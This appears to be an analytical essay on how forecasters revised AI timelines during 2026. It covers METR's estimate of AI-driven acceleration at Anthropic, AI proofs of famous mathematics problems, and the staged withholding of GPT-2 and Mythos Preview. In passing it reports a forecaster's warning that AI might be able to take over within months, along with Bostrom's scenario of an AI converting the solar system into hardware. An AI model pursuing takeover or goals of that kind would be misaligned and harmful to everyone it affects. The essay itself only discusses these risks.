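Going from 1 to 19 takes log₂ 19, or about 4.25, doublings. At 5 months each, that is just over 21 months, which gives May 2028. Changing one number at a time shows how much the date depends on each.

| Change to Kokotajlo's estimates | Automated Coder arrives |
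|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| Uplift today is 1.2× | May 2029 |
| Uplift today is 4× | September 2027 |
| Excess doubles every 3.6 months | November 2027 |
| Automated Coder needs 32× | September 2028 |

The values in the table all have some support. The 4× comes from an April survey of Anthropic employees. The 1.2× is the top of the range that Lifland and colleagues took from METR's February follow-up to its trial with experienced programmers. However, the review *Vibe Coding* had described the same follow-up as showing a continued slowdown. METR thought its figures were too low, because programmers who expected AI to help a lot were less willing to join a trial in which they might have to work without it.

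The doubling time is the weakest of the three. The figure in Anthropic's surveys rose from 1.25× to 4× in seven months, which implies a doubling every two months. But the first figure is a median from 30 of the heaviest users of Claude Code, and the second is a geometric mean from a later survey. The forecasters lengthened the result to about 3.5 months because Mythos Preview was ahead of the usual trend. Kokotajlo raised it to 5 months, partly out of respect for the views of Lifland and Greenblatt.

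Their other new method used revenue. The leading company's annual revenue had risen tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. The team extended this trend to the revenue it thought a company with an Automated Coder would have. An advantage of this method is that customers pay only for what they find useful, but revenue also depends on how many chips a company devotes to serving them.

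Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods, including time horizon, gave nearly the same date, and he became slightly more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because he supplied the estimates for each method and already had a date in mind. The team acknowledged that it might have been unconsciously biased, though members had tried not to look at the results while choosing estimates. Lifland instead moved the model's date later to allow for undiscovered mistakes. He had done the same for *AI 2027* and thought he had been right to.

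The forecasters also compared actual progress with that scenario. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. By August they put it at 70% to 90%. At 75% of that pace, an Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027. The August medians are not strictly comparable with earlier ones, because the team now assumed that companies would go as fast as technically possible. Previously, some members had allowed for political delays and others had not.

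### METR's estimate for Anthropic

On 5 November METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR's staff had worked there for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined data on unreleased models, computing power and staffing. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

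METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence was the company's own version of the ECI, on which scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowered the figure to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports METR's suggestion that the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are.

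METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up, although other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025 (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

Outsiders can't check the 80% because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to a notice at the top of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic's stated aim was to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to disclose that redactions had occurred. It added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR had seen this evidence when it made its judgment, so the case differs from a company showing only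 its successes. But readers have to trust METR's judgment, and Anthropic decided which parts of the argument they could examine.

Cotra (2026) explained the next day, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, that a doubling of progress implies a much larger effect on the researchers themselves. She had not worked on the assessment or seen the redacted parts. Suppose that half of the normal growth in capability comes from better methods and half from more computing power for training. If total growth doubles while computing power grows as before, the part due to better methods must triple, because (3 + 1)/2 = 2. Finding better methods takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and the number of experiments is fixed, progress on methods rises with the square root of labour, so tripling it takes nine times the labour.

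Cotra's range from this reasoning was 4 to 9 times. She raised her guess to about 10 because faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner. Anthropic's staff informally reported about 12. But the result depends heavily on the square root. If the exponent on labour is two-thirds instead of one-half, tripling progress takes only about five times the labour.

One forecaster had already described how they would react to such a number. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from April, defined a true 4× gain as equivalent to every employee working four hours for each hour that passed. The forecaster thought such a gain very unlikely but would, in the words of the full title, "radically shorten" their timelines if it were real.

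### A speed-up the model gave less than 4%

On 10 November the AI Futures Project published new forecasts. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) converted METR's two figures into a 1.7× speed-up due to AI alone. (Adding 80% of the extra 0.9 in METR's measurement to 1 gives 1.72×.) Less than three months earlier, the project's model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%, even in its most aggressive version, which used Kokotajlo's estimates.

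All the authors now thought that a *superhuman AI researcher* would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. The term means, roughly, AI good enough that a company would rather have only AI researchers than the best human researchers working without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would be able to outperform top experts at virtually all cognitive work before 2028, and they called for an industry-wide pause.

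The team reached these dates by running its existing model many times and keeping only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate. Half of those had a superhuman researcher by February 2027. When the team also required a speed-up of only 1.2× in May, the date moved later, because this ruled out many of the futures with faster growth. Among simpler methods, extending the recent growth in AI's research judgment gave July or September 2027, and extending employees' reports of their own uplift gave mid-2028.

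Keeping only the futures that match METR's estimate treats that estimate as correct. A reader who took the 4% seriously should have been more cautious. Suppose METR would report a result like this with probability 0.8 if AI really was speeding progress up by 1.7× or more, and with probability 0.1 if it was not, since noisy benchmarks or something else could produce the same result. The chance that the speed-up is real then rises from 4% to 25%, a large update that still leaves it unlikely.

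The forecasters had good reason to think that 4% was too low, though, because it came from a model they had never fully trusted. Starting from 15%, the same evidence leads to 59%. Other information was available too. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, pointed out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5× six weeks earlier, in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5. Greenblatt had expected only 1.15× to 1.3× for the year. Mowshowitz made only minor changes to his own forecast and was surprised that so many people were surprised. He thought that people were probably right to make big revisions, but that the need for them showed an earlier mistake, much as Carlsmith had argued about the reaction to GPT-4.

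The team published only five days after METR and warned that its modelling might contain errors. It looked for reasons why its model had failed but reached no firm conclusion. A model that assigned a probability of less than 4% to the present situation may also be wrong about what follows.

### "People are updating too quickly"

Many others revised their forecasts that month. Within three months, the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel went from putting superintelligence at least "the better part of a decade" away to expecting it by 2030 and possibly in 2027. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) attributes the change to AI's progress in easily checked fields and to METR's findings. Paul Christiano, long known for expecting fairly smooth progress, warned that AI might be able to take over within 6 to 12 months, according to *Quickly, There’s No Time* (Mowshowitz,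 2026). By 19 November the trade press was covering the revisions, including in *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026), which covered experts who thought superintelligence might arrive within a year or so.

Karthik Tadepalli had written an explainer that largely endorsed METR's findings, but he became uneasy about how people were using them. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026), he objected that the evidence concerns only the automation of AI research. People with long timelines often accept that AI may soon do such research well, but they doubt that it can then quickly master everything else, because other fields lack the necessary data. METR's report doesn't address that step, so it gives them no reason to change their minds about it.

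This is a strong objection to the 35% to 65% forecast for AI that outperforms experts in every field. It is a much weaker objection to the forecast of a superhuman AI researcher, because METR measured progress towards exactly that. The report also has some relevance to the later step. Suppose a doubter gave a superhuman researcher a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, and a 10% chance that broad superintelligence would then follow within months. The doubter's overall estimate would be 2%. Raising the 20% to 50% would bring it to 5%, even if the 10% stayed the same.

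Tadepalli also suspected that Anthropic was making faster progress because its researchers had more computing power for experiments. METR had ruled out a different explanation, growth in the *training* compute used to build the final models. If computing power for experiments is the main cause, progress should slow once the supply of chips stops growing so fast, whereas gains from AI improving AI research could keep compounding. METR's 80% guess implies that its staff thought AI mattered more, but their reasons are redacted.

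The size of the speed-up also matters for safety under Anthropic's own policy, which sets a threshold at progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI helped much, provided AI is plausibly the cause. In the week of METR's report, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra thought it already had. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed a separate early warning threshold.

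### Sooner, later, sooner again

A chart published in April 2026 collects forecasts from people who had given at least two dates for AGI. In 2023 and 2024, most moved their dates earlier. In 2025, everyone who changed their date except Benjamin Todd moved it later, including Kokotajlo, Lifland and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Between January and April 2026, everyone who changed their date moved it earlier. The chart is approximate because the forecasters defined AGI differently, and its maker rounded their forecasts to four dates and sometimes guessed their ranges.

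Economists' test for excess movement can help check whether reversals like these are overreactions to the latest release. If a forecaster starts at probability *p* and updates correctly, the squares of all later changes, summed until the question is settled, should average *p*(1 − *p*). Greenblatt's estimate for the automation of AI research by the end of 2028 went from 25% to 15% after GPT-5, then to about 26% in the spring. The squared changes total 0.10² + 0.11², or 0.022, while the expected total is 0.25 × 0.75, or 0.19. He could make about fifteen more changes of that size before reaching the average. One forecaster's estimates on one question can't prove good judgment, but two changes of about ten points are well within what to expect from someone responding honestly to mixed evidence.

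The evidence had changed. GPT-5 fell short of what fast progress would have produced by August 2025, but three models released over the following months performed better than Greenblatt had expected.

The moves within 2026 raise the opposite worry, that forecasters react too little. Kokotajlo brought forward his median for Automated Coder in April and again in August, then his date for a superhuman researcher in November. If he had fully accounted for the evidence each time, each revision would have been roughly as likely to move the date later as earlier, and three moves earlier in a row would happen about one time in eight. That is weak evidence that he was updating too little. Similar moves by other forecasters add less evidence than their number suggests, because these forecasters were watching the same models and reading one another's work.

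The chart's maker noted that a good reasoner shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their next update, but he still took the series of shifts toward earlier dates as a reason to move his own forecast earlier immediately. Someone who followed that reasoning at the end of 2025 would have moved their forecast later, just before new evidence pointed to earlier dates.

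## Mathematics: from the Erdős claims to the Riemann hypothesis

Hardly anyone foresaw how far AI would get in mathematics by the end of 2026, but an unusual number of people had written down their expectations. In November 2021, in the debate where they also argued about AlphaGo, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky estimated the chance that an AI would reach a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for school students, by 2025. Christiano said 8% and Yudkowsky said at least 16%.

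Christiano (2022), in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, also wrote down how he would react to a gold medal. His probability of transformative AI by 2040 would rise from 25% to about 40%, and his probability of a very abrupt takeoff from 30% to 50%. These are Bayes factors of 2 and about 2.3. He did not say how he would react to a failure, but with an 8% chance of a gold medal, conservation of expected evidence implies that a failure should have lowered his 2040 probability by a little over one percentage point (0.08 × 40% + 0.92 × 23.7% = 25%).

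He also promised Yudkowsky one "bit" of credit for a win, because Yudkowsky had considered a win twice as likely as he had. A failure would have earned Christiano only about an eighth of a bit. One reader thought a full bit was far too much for a question that neither man had studied for long, and Christiano agreed that it would be reasonable to update very little.

After OpenAI's and Google's models reached gold-medal scores in July 2025, Christiano confirmed that he had lost his bet. He had said he would update somewhat less if the models failed the sixth and hardest problem, and both did. Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities?* had also pointed out before the contest that a specialized Google system had already solved four of the six problems in 2024, so part of his update was overdue.

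### GPT-5 and the Erdős problems

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed thousands of questions. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, lists more than 1,000 of them on a website, each marked as open or solved. In October 2025 Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI joked online that GPT-5 had "solved" one by finding that somebody had already solved it 20 years earlier. His colleague Mark Sellke then posted that GPT-5 had identified ten problems "listed as open". Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice-president for science, later announced that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems", according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*.

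Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", as quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's 'Embarrassing' Math* (2025). On his site, "open" means only that he doesn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found published solutions that he had missed. According to The Decoder, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, called the episode "embarrassing", and Weil deleted his post.

Critics used the mistake against OpenAI's larger claims. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long doubted language models, pointed out that Bubeck had earlier led a paper describing GPT-4 as an early, incomplete form of AGI. Olson (2025), in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, wrote that the company's path to superintelligence was "looking ever fuzzier". Marcus gave a fair reason for caution about the next announcement from the same people. Olson's conclusion doesn't follow, because a false report of a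 proof is little evidence of what the model will be able to prove a year later.

The suspicion was right at first. On Christmas morning Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, posted what he and his friend Liam Price believed was the first Erdős problem solved by a language model alone. Within hours another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the question in 1977. But on 4 January 2026 the pair had a solution to Problem 728 from GPT-5.2 Pro, and nobody could find an earlier one. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reports that in January a team led by Google DeepMind ran its Gemini model on 700 problems marked as open. The team solved four and found forgotten solutions to nine more, so the model was still better at searching than at proving. By May another DeepMind team had solved 9 of 353, at a few hundred dollars per problem.

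On 20 May, seven months after the deleted post, OpenAI announced a counterexample to Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, which most mathematicians had believed. This time the company published comments from nine leading mathematicians with the result. Timothy Gowers wrote that he would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's top journals, "without any hesitation".

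### What experts had expected

Forecasters had also answered questions about much harder problems, especially the Millennium Prize Problems. The Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million for each of these seven problems since 2000. Mathematicians had solved one of them before September 2026.

| Forecast made | Who | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | AI researchers, median | AI solves a major open problem, such as a Millennium problem | About 2054 |
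| 2025 | LEAP experts, median | AI solves a Millennium problem or gives substantial help | 20% by 2030, 60% by 2040 |
| 2025 | Dan Mayland, a superforecaster | The same | 2% by 2027, 40% by 2030, 80% by 2040 |
| 2025 | Benjamin Todd | AI solves a Millennium problem | 7% by the end of 2027 |
| Autumn 2026 | LEAP superforecasters | Someone solves a further Millennium problem | 10% by the end of 2026 |
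| October 2026 | Terence Tao | An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis | 2050 |
| November 2026 | Metaculus | Someone settles the Riemann hypothesis | 2035 |

The 2054 figure comes from the 2024 round of AI Impacts' survey. Todd (2026) cites it in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, alongside his own mistaken expectations. He had not expected progress on the FrontierMath benchmark to be so fast, and he had expected a wide gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas. He credits Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, as one of the few who predicted the advance. Marcus had called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

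*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports LEAP's forecast of 60% by 2040, which looks far too cautious, but the question's wording justifies some of the caution about earlier dates. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Mayland explains that a problem counted as solved only when the Clay Institute said so, and that the institute waits at least two years after publication. He gave 2% because a solution would have had to appear by the end of 2025 to count by the end of 2027. If Todd, who was on the same panel, was answering the same question when he gave 7%, his forecast was too high for the question as worded, though much too low for the event he had in mind.

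Mayland's 40% estimate was influenced most by Hassabis's remark in early 2025 that DeepMind might be a year and a half from solving a Millennium problem. Mayland had to decide whether this was hype from an interested party. Hassabis turned out to be almost right about the date, but DeepMind was not the company that solved one.

### Navier–Stokes and the October manuscripts

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. The prize question asks whether a smooth flow can develop a singularity, a point where the fluid's velocity grows without limit. On 1 September 2026 OpenAI heard rumours that somebody had resolved two Millennium problems, and set an unreleased model to work on all the open ones. By the company's account, which Willison quotes, its agents resolved the Navier–Stokes problem by finding a singularity, about 88 hours after the first agent started. Translating the proof into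 Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step, took another 17 hours.

Tristan Buckmaster of New York University alleged that OpenAI had taken up the problem after learning that he and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, were using a particular method on a related one. Scientific American reported that OpenAI denied the allegations. The dispute matters for forecasting as well as for credit, because if people had already found the right approach, the result shows less about what AI can do from scratch. In *Transformation*, Kakaes describes 10,000 agents working under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians on a problem that already had a long research programme. Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger result in November.

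On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 problems. One proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimization problems are hard to solve even approximately. Dana Moshkovitz had worked on the conjecture for much of her career. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), her husband Scott Aaronson, a complexity theorist at the University of Texas at Austin, reports that she found the paper so badly written that nobody could read it without help from an AI.

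In *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, the computer scientist Gasarch (2026) graded his own forecasts for that conjecture. In 2006 he expected a proof by 2011, which was wrong. In 2016 he expected one by 2026, which was right. In January 2026 he moved the date to 2046. This was also literally right, but he had been thinking of 10 to 20 years, and the proof came that autumn, so his revision went in the wrong direction.

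### The Riemann hypothesis

Mathematicians have known since 1896 that there are about *n*/ln *n* primes up to any large number *n*. The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, is, in Aaronson's version, that the primes are distributed almost as if each number *x* had a 1/ln *x* chance of being prime, so that the number of primes up to *n* differs from the expected number by not much more than √*n*. For example, there are about 38 billion primes below a trillion, and the square root of a trillion is only a million. An equivalent statement is that all the relevant zeros of the zeta function lie on a single line.

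AI had been getting closer to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis for months. In the summer, Anthropic told Claude to "take a real stab" at it. Claude soon gave up on a full proof, but it raised the share of zeros proven to lie on the critical line from 41.6% to 67.2%. Scientific American's *No, AI didn’t just solve the thorniest problem in math* was accurate about that result. In October, an AI proved that no zero is more than 3/8 away from the line, down from a previous limit of 1/2. When asked at a dinner on 19 November whether a full proof was still several years off, Aaronson answered that nobody should be sure of such things any more.

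Alpöge announced the proof the next morning. He had worked on it with Claude for about six weeks and released it as 17 million lines of Lean. Gasarch had warned in October that Lean can only confirm the theorem as typed, which may differ from the one intended. That risk was small here because experts had already vetted the statement, which came from Lean's shared library, Mathlib. The Lean and Mathlib communities used two independent tools to confirm that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement, and certified the proof on 21 November (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Sutherland (2026) reported in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that all 175,187 modules compiled and that the theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms.

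| Result | Released | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes singularity | September | Proved and checked in Lean; too recent for the Clay Institute's two-year rule |
| OpenAI's 722 manuscripts | 6 October | Some checked in Lean, others awaiting human readers |
| Riemann hypothesis | 20 November | Proved and certified; a 76,000-line version also passed; the Clay Institute still lists it as open |
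| VP ≠ VNP | 23 November | Two separate proofs, from Anthropic and OpenAI, both checked in Lean |

Aaronson (2026) noted in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that developers had retracted several AI results that lacked Lean certificates, but none that had them. Understanding the proofs will take much longer than checking them.

*Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026) reports that, days before the announcement, the central Metaculus estimate for a proof was 2035. It had been in the 2040s as recently as July. Many Metaculus users rarely revisit their forecasts, so active users probably expected a proof somewhat sooner. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) also cites Tao's estimate of 2050 and the superforecasters' figure of 10%.

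These forecasts were poor, but less absurd than they look. If the chance is the same every year, a median eight and a half years away means about 8% a year, so an early proof was always possible. A forecaster with a median one year away would have assigned about 8.5 times as much probability to a proof in that particular week. That ratio is the Bayes factor in favour of the one-year forecast over the longer one. It is large, but not large enough to change the mind of somebody who started out 99% sure that the longer forecast was right.

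### The other results of that week

Three days after the Riemann proof, Anthropic and OpenAI each proved that VP ≠ VNP. The conjecture, which Leslie Valiant made in the 1970s, compares two ways of combining the numbers in a square grid. For a 2 × 2 grid with rows *a*, *b* and *c*, *d*, they are:

- determinant = *ad* − *bc*
- permanent = *ad* + *bc*

A computer can find the determinant of a large grid quickly, because the minus signs in its formula allow shortcuts. Valiant conjectured that no such shortcut exists for the permanent, which has the same formula without the minus signs, if the computer may only add and multiply. Anthropic proved that the number of operations needed for an *n*-by-*n* grid must grow at least as fast as 2 to the power *c*(log *n*)^(4/3), for some constant *c*. This bound grows faster than any fixed power of *n* but much more slowly than 2ⁿ, which is roughly the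 number of operations the best known method uses.

On 24 November OpenAI proved that the number of steps a computer needs to multiply two *n* × *n* grids of numbers grows as *n*^ω, with ω exactly 9/4. The schoolbook method has an exponent of 3, Volker Strassen lowered it to 2.81 in the late 1960s, and many experts expected the true value to be 2. The same evening OpenAI proved that the Fourier transform, a basic tool of signal processing, needs about *N*√(log *N*) operations, fewer than the *N* log *N* of the standard method. Three academics also used GPT-6.2 Astra to find the first non-random algorithm that builds a minimum spanning tree, the cheapest network connecting a set of points, in time proportional to the size of the input. They credited the main ideas entirely to the AI.

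### The price of P versus NP

The most famous problem still open is P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. On the betting site Kalshi, the implied probability that somebody will resolve it before 2028 rose from 5% to more than 50% in about a week.

Going from 5% to 50% means going from odds of 1:19 to 1:1, which would require a Bayes factor of about 19. The Riemann proof alone is unlikely to be such strong evidence. Suppose a trader had given an AI proof of this kind in 2026 a 30% chance if P versus NP would be solved before 2028, and a 9% chance otherwise. The trader's overall probability for the proof would have been about 10%, the figure superforecasters gave for another Millennium problem by the end of the year. The Bayes factor is then 3.3, which raises the price from 5% to 15%.

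The complexity results would have to contribute a further factor of 5.7 to reach 50%. They are more relevant, because researchers had regarded VP ≠ VNP as a warm-up for P versus NP since the 1970s. But they came from much the same models within days of the Riemann proof, so a trader who had already raised their opinion of those models should not have given each result full weight.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, called the jump an overreaction. He also thought 5% had been too low, and he had no strong opinion on the new price for 2028. These views are consistent, because a market price can move more than the week's news justifies and still end up reasonable if it hadn't reflected earlier news.

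| Price before that week | Bayes factor needed to reach 50% | Price after evidence with a factor of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 21% |
| 10% | 9 | 36% |
| 20% | 4 | 56% |

AI had already resolved Navier–Stokes and refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how slow any algorithm for the hardest NP problems must be. Mowshowitz, who follows AI more closely than almost anyone, had not known the market existed, so the old 5% may have reflected a few traders who had overlooked these results.

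The other prices support his complaint better. Traders put the chance of a verified resolution before 2027, then 37 days away, at 16%. If the chance per day were constant, a 50% chance over the 13 months to 2028 would imply only about 6% in the first 37 days. Mowshowitz thought the 16% price was too high and the prices for 2029, 2030 and 2035 too low. Traders seem to have reacted most strongly in their forecasts for the next few weeks, where the case for doing so was weakest.

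### Aaronson and Fortnow

Complexity theorists who saw the same results disagreed about what would come next. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), Aaronson wrote that he felt "for the first time ever, that a proof of P ≠ NP is not far". He was shocked that OpenAI could prove any value of ω above 2. He had never expected that to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP, so he took the result as strong evidence that such a proof was not far off.

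Aaronson's confidence that P ≠ NP is true barely moved. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), he put it at 97% before the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, 95% after it and 96% after VP ≠ VNP. He did change his mind about when a proof will come, but gave no number for that. He wrote that it might come tomorrow or in a year, and that nobody knows.

Lance Fortnow does not expect a proof of P ≠ NP in his lifetime "by man or machine". He gave the technical reason in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), on the blog he writes with Gasarch. A proof of P ≠ NP has to rule out every efficient program, whereas a proof of VP ≠ VNP has to rule out only methods that add and multiply, which may be much weaker. For instance, by trying random numbers, a computer can quickly test whether a formula built from additions and multiplications always equals zero, but the matching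 question about formulas built from AND and OR is as hard as any problem in NP. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), Fortnow compared using language models to tackle P versus NP to sending cavemen to the moon.

A commenter replied that AI may soon do centuries' worth of research in months, so Fortnow was in effect betting against centuries of human work. People could once have said the same about the Kepler conjecture on stacking spheres, which also required ruling out every possible arrangement, but mathematicians eventually proved it.

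Fortnow makes a good case that VP ≠ VNP should shift opinion less than its name suggests, but that case doesn't justify "in my lifetime", which covers decades of tools that nobody has seen. His own record should also make him hesitate. In 2022 he thought AI was a long way from filling in the details of his informal proofs. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 4 November 2026), he admitted that he had failed to imagine AI finding the proofs itself and had given up predicting what it would prove next. He made an exception for P versus NP, which he thinks needs techniques that AI won't invent on its own.

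### Does success in mathematics carry over?

Yudkowsky argued that the methods behind the Riemann proof should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including making better AI. He compared the proof to a private company announcing that it had a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%. That is below weapons grade, but the same process might enrich it further. He also thought the proof answered the old objection that AI had solved only the famous problems that happened to be easy for machines, because people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as a warning sign.

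Some people had linked an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis with danger. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland, who later ran the checks, said in 2024 that an AI able to prove the hypothesis was "not one I'd want to meet". Other examples are weaker. In Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, an AI converts the solar system into computer hardware to work on the hypothesis, but the scenario illustrates a badly chosen goal. Häggström, a mathematician who agrees with Yudkowsky, remembered a 2019 essay by Scott Alexander as another case, but when he looked it up, he found it was about P versus NP.

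One reply is that the problem must have been easier than everybody thought. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute agreed, but said that finding far more efficient AI algorithms might also be easier than expected. He is right that the reply offers little comfort, but he needs to argue for the possibility he raises, because the two tasks differ in how much is lost on a wrong guess.

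A program can check a proof quickly and with near certainty. One of Sutherland's independent checkers checked the entire Riemann proof in under 28 minutes. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of finding the right idea on each independent attempt. With 500 attempts and a reliable checker, it will succeed 99% of the time. If each attempt needs an expensive experiment and the company can pay for only ten, the same model will succeed less than 10% of the time. Much AI research is closer to the second case, as Greenblatt found when he gave agents a research problem. Only part of AI research therefore counts as "anything you can definitely test."

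Williams's broader concern is that the ability might not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and programming. AI might prove the hardest theorems and still struggle to plan a wedding. Häggström counters that AI research is itself close to those fields. Both could be right, in which case the proof is decent evidence about progress inside AI companies but poor evidence about most other work.

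The other objection is that people still guided the machines. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) argues that human researchers set the agenda and supplied the initial strategies. Alpöge's account partly fits this. He had Claude combine two quite different ideas in a simplified setting and then led it to the real problem's counterpart, after which "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Tao had said in March that a proof would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. Alpöge seems to have supplied the start of that connection and Claude most of what followed. People contributed much less to the spanning-tree algorithm.

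Human guidance counts against the claim that AI can do research alone. It is a weaker objection to the claim that AI will speed up research, because AI companies also employ experts who can guide a model. Alpöge needed about six weeks with Claude for a problem that mathematicians had been unable to solve since 1859.

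## Holding back a model: GPT-2 in 2019 and Claude Mythos Preview in 2026

After an alarming demonstration, outsiders can change their forecasts, and the model's developer can also limit who gets to use it. OpenAI did this in February 2019 with GPT-2, a language model that could write passable news stories. Anthropic did it in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at finding security flaws in software. Many researchers mocked OpenAI's decision, while outside tests gave Anthropic's considerable support. Neither company had to think disaster was likely, because a small chance of great harm can justify a delay, though unnecessary warnings also do damage.

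### GPT-2's staged release

OpenAI trained GPT-2 on text from 8 million web pages. The largest version had 1.5 billion *parameters*, the adjustable weights in a neural network. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) showed the model continuing a prompt with a page or more of coherent text. Getting a good sample took a few tries, and the model sometimes described fires burning under water.

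OpenAI worried that people would use models like GPT-2 to write misleading news articles, impersonate others, fill social media with faked or abusive posts, and produce spam and phishing messages. It therefore published only a much smaller version of GPT-2 at first. It called the decision "an experiment", said it was not sure it was the right one, and acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the work. It hoped to give the field time to discuss what to do. Over the next nine months, it released the larger versions in stages.

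| Release in 2019 | Parameters | How credible readers found the text (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

Readers found text from the fourth and last version of GPT-2 only slightly more credible than text from the third, which made OpenAI more willing to publish the fourth. Its partners had found that people could misuse GPT-2. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies adapted it to write propaganda for four extremist ideologies. In a Cornell University study that OpenAI described in August, 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, against 83% for real New York Times articles, although a person had helped to select the samples. OpenAI thought its own detector, which caught about 95% of the full model's output, was too unreliable to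 use alone. But by November the company had seen "no strong evidence of misuse", though it admitted that it couldn't know of every case.

### "Should we stop making babies then?"

Many language researchers thought the alarm was silly. The Next Web reprinted a post in which Yann LeCun joked that every new human might also spread fake news and asked whether people should stop having babies. Another researcher complained in The Next Web that journalists had seen the large model before publication but no researchers he knew of had.

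Zachary Lipton, who works on machine learning, made a more detailed case in an essay on Zeus News. He thought GPT-2 was good but ordinary work that dozens of labs might have matched within a month or two. He had trained networks to write fake product reviews in 2015, and he accepted that fake text was a risk. But he saw no benefit in withholding one model when everyone else was about to build their own, and he thought a publicity stunt was a bad way to start a serious discussion.

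Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, estimated that copying GPT-2 would cost about $100,000 and take at least a couple of months, which would give people some time to prepare. However, a government planning a disinformation campaign could easily afford this, while many of the small groups that might build defences could not. He concluded that he did not know whether OpenAI should release the model.

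Lipton was right that the lead would be short. By August OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chipmaker Nvidia had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters. If so many others could have caused the same harm, the delay can't have prevented much of it.

OpenAI's best defence is that it wanted developers to make a habit of releasing models cautiously before they needed to. Yudkowsky made a similar argument about safety research in his "fire alarm" essay. OpenAI expected the problems to grow as models improved, and it completed its staged release in November, even though larger models were already available, to give developers of "future powerful models" a test case. Hugging Face and a team from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington followed OpenAI in holding back large models, and an independent programmer who had trained a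 full-size copy of GPT-2 decided not to publish it.

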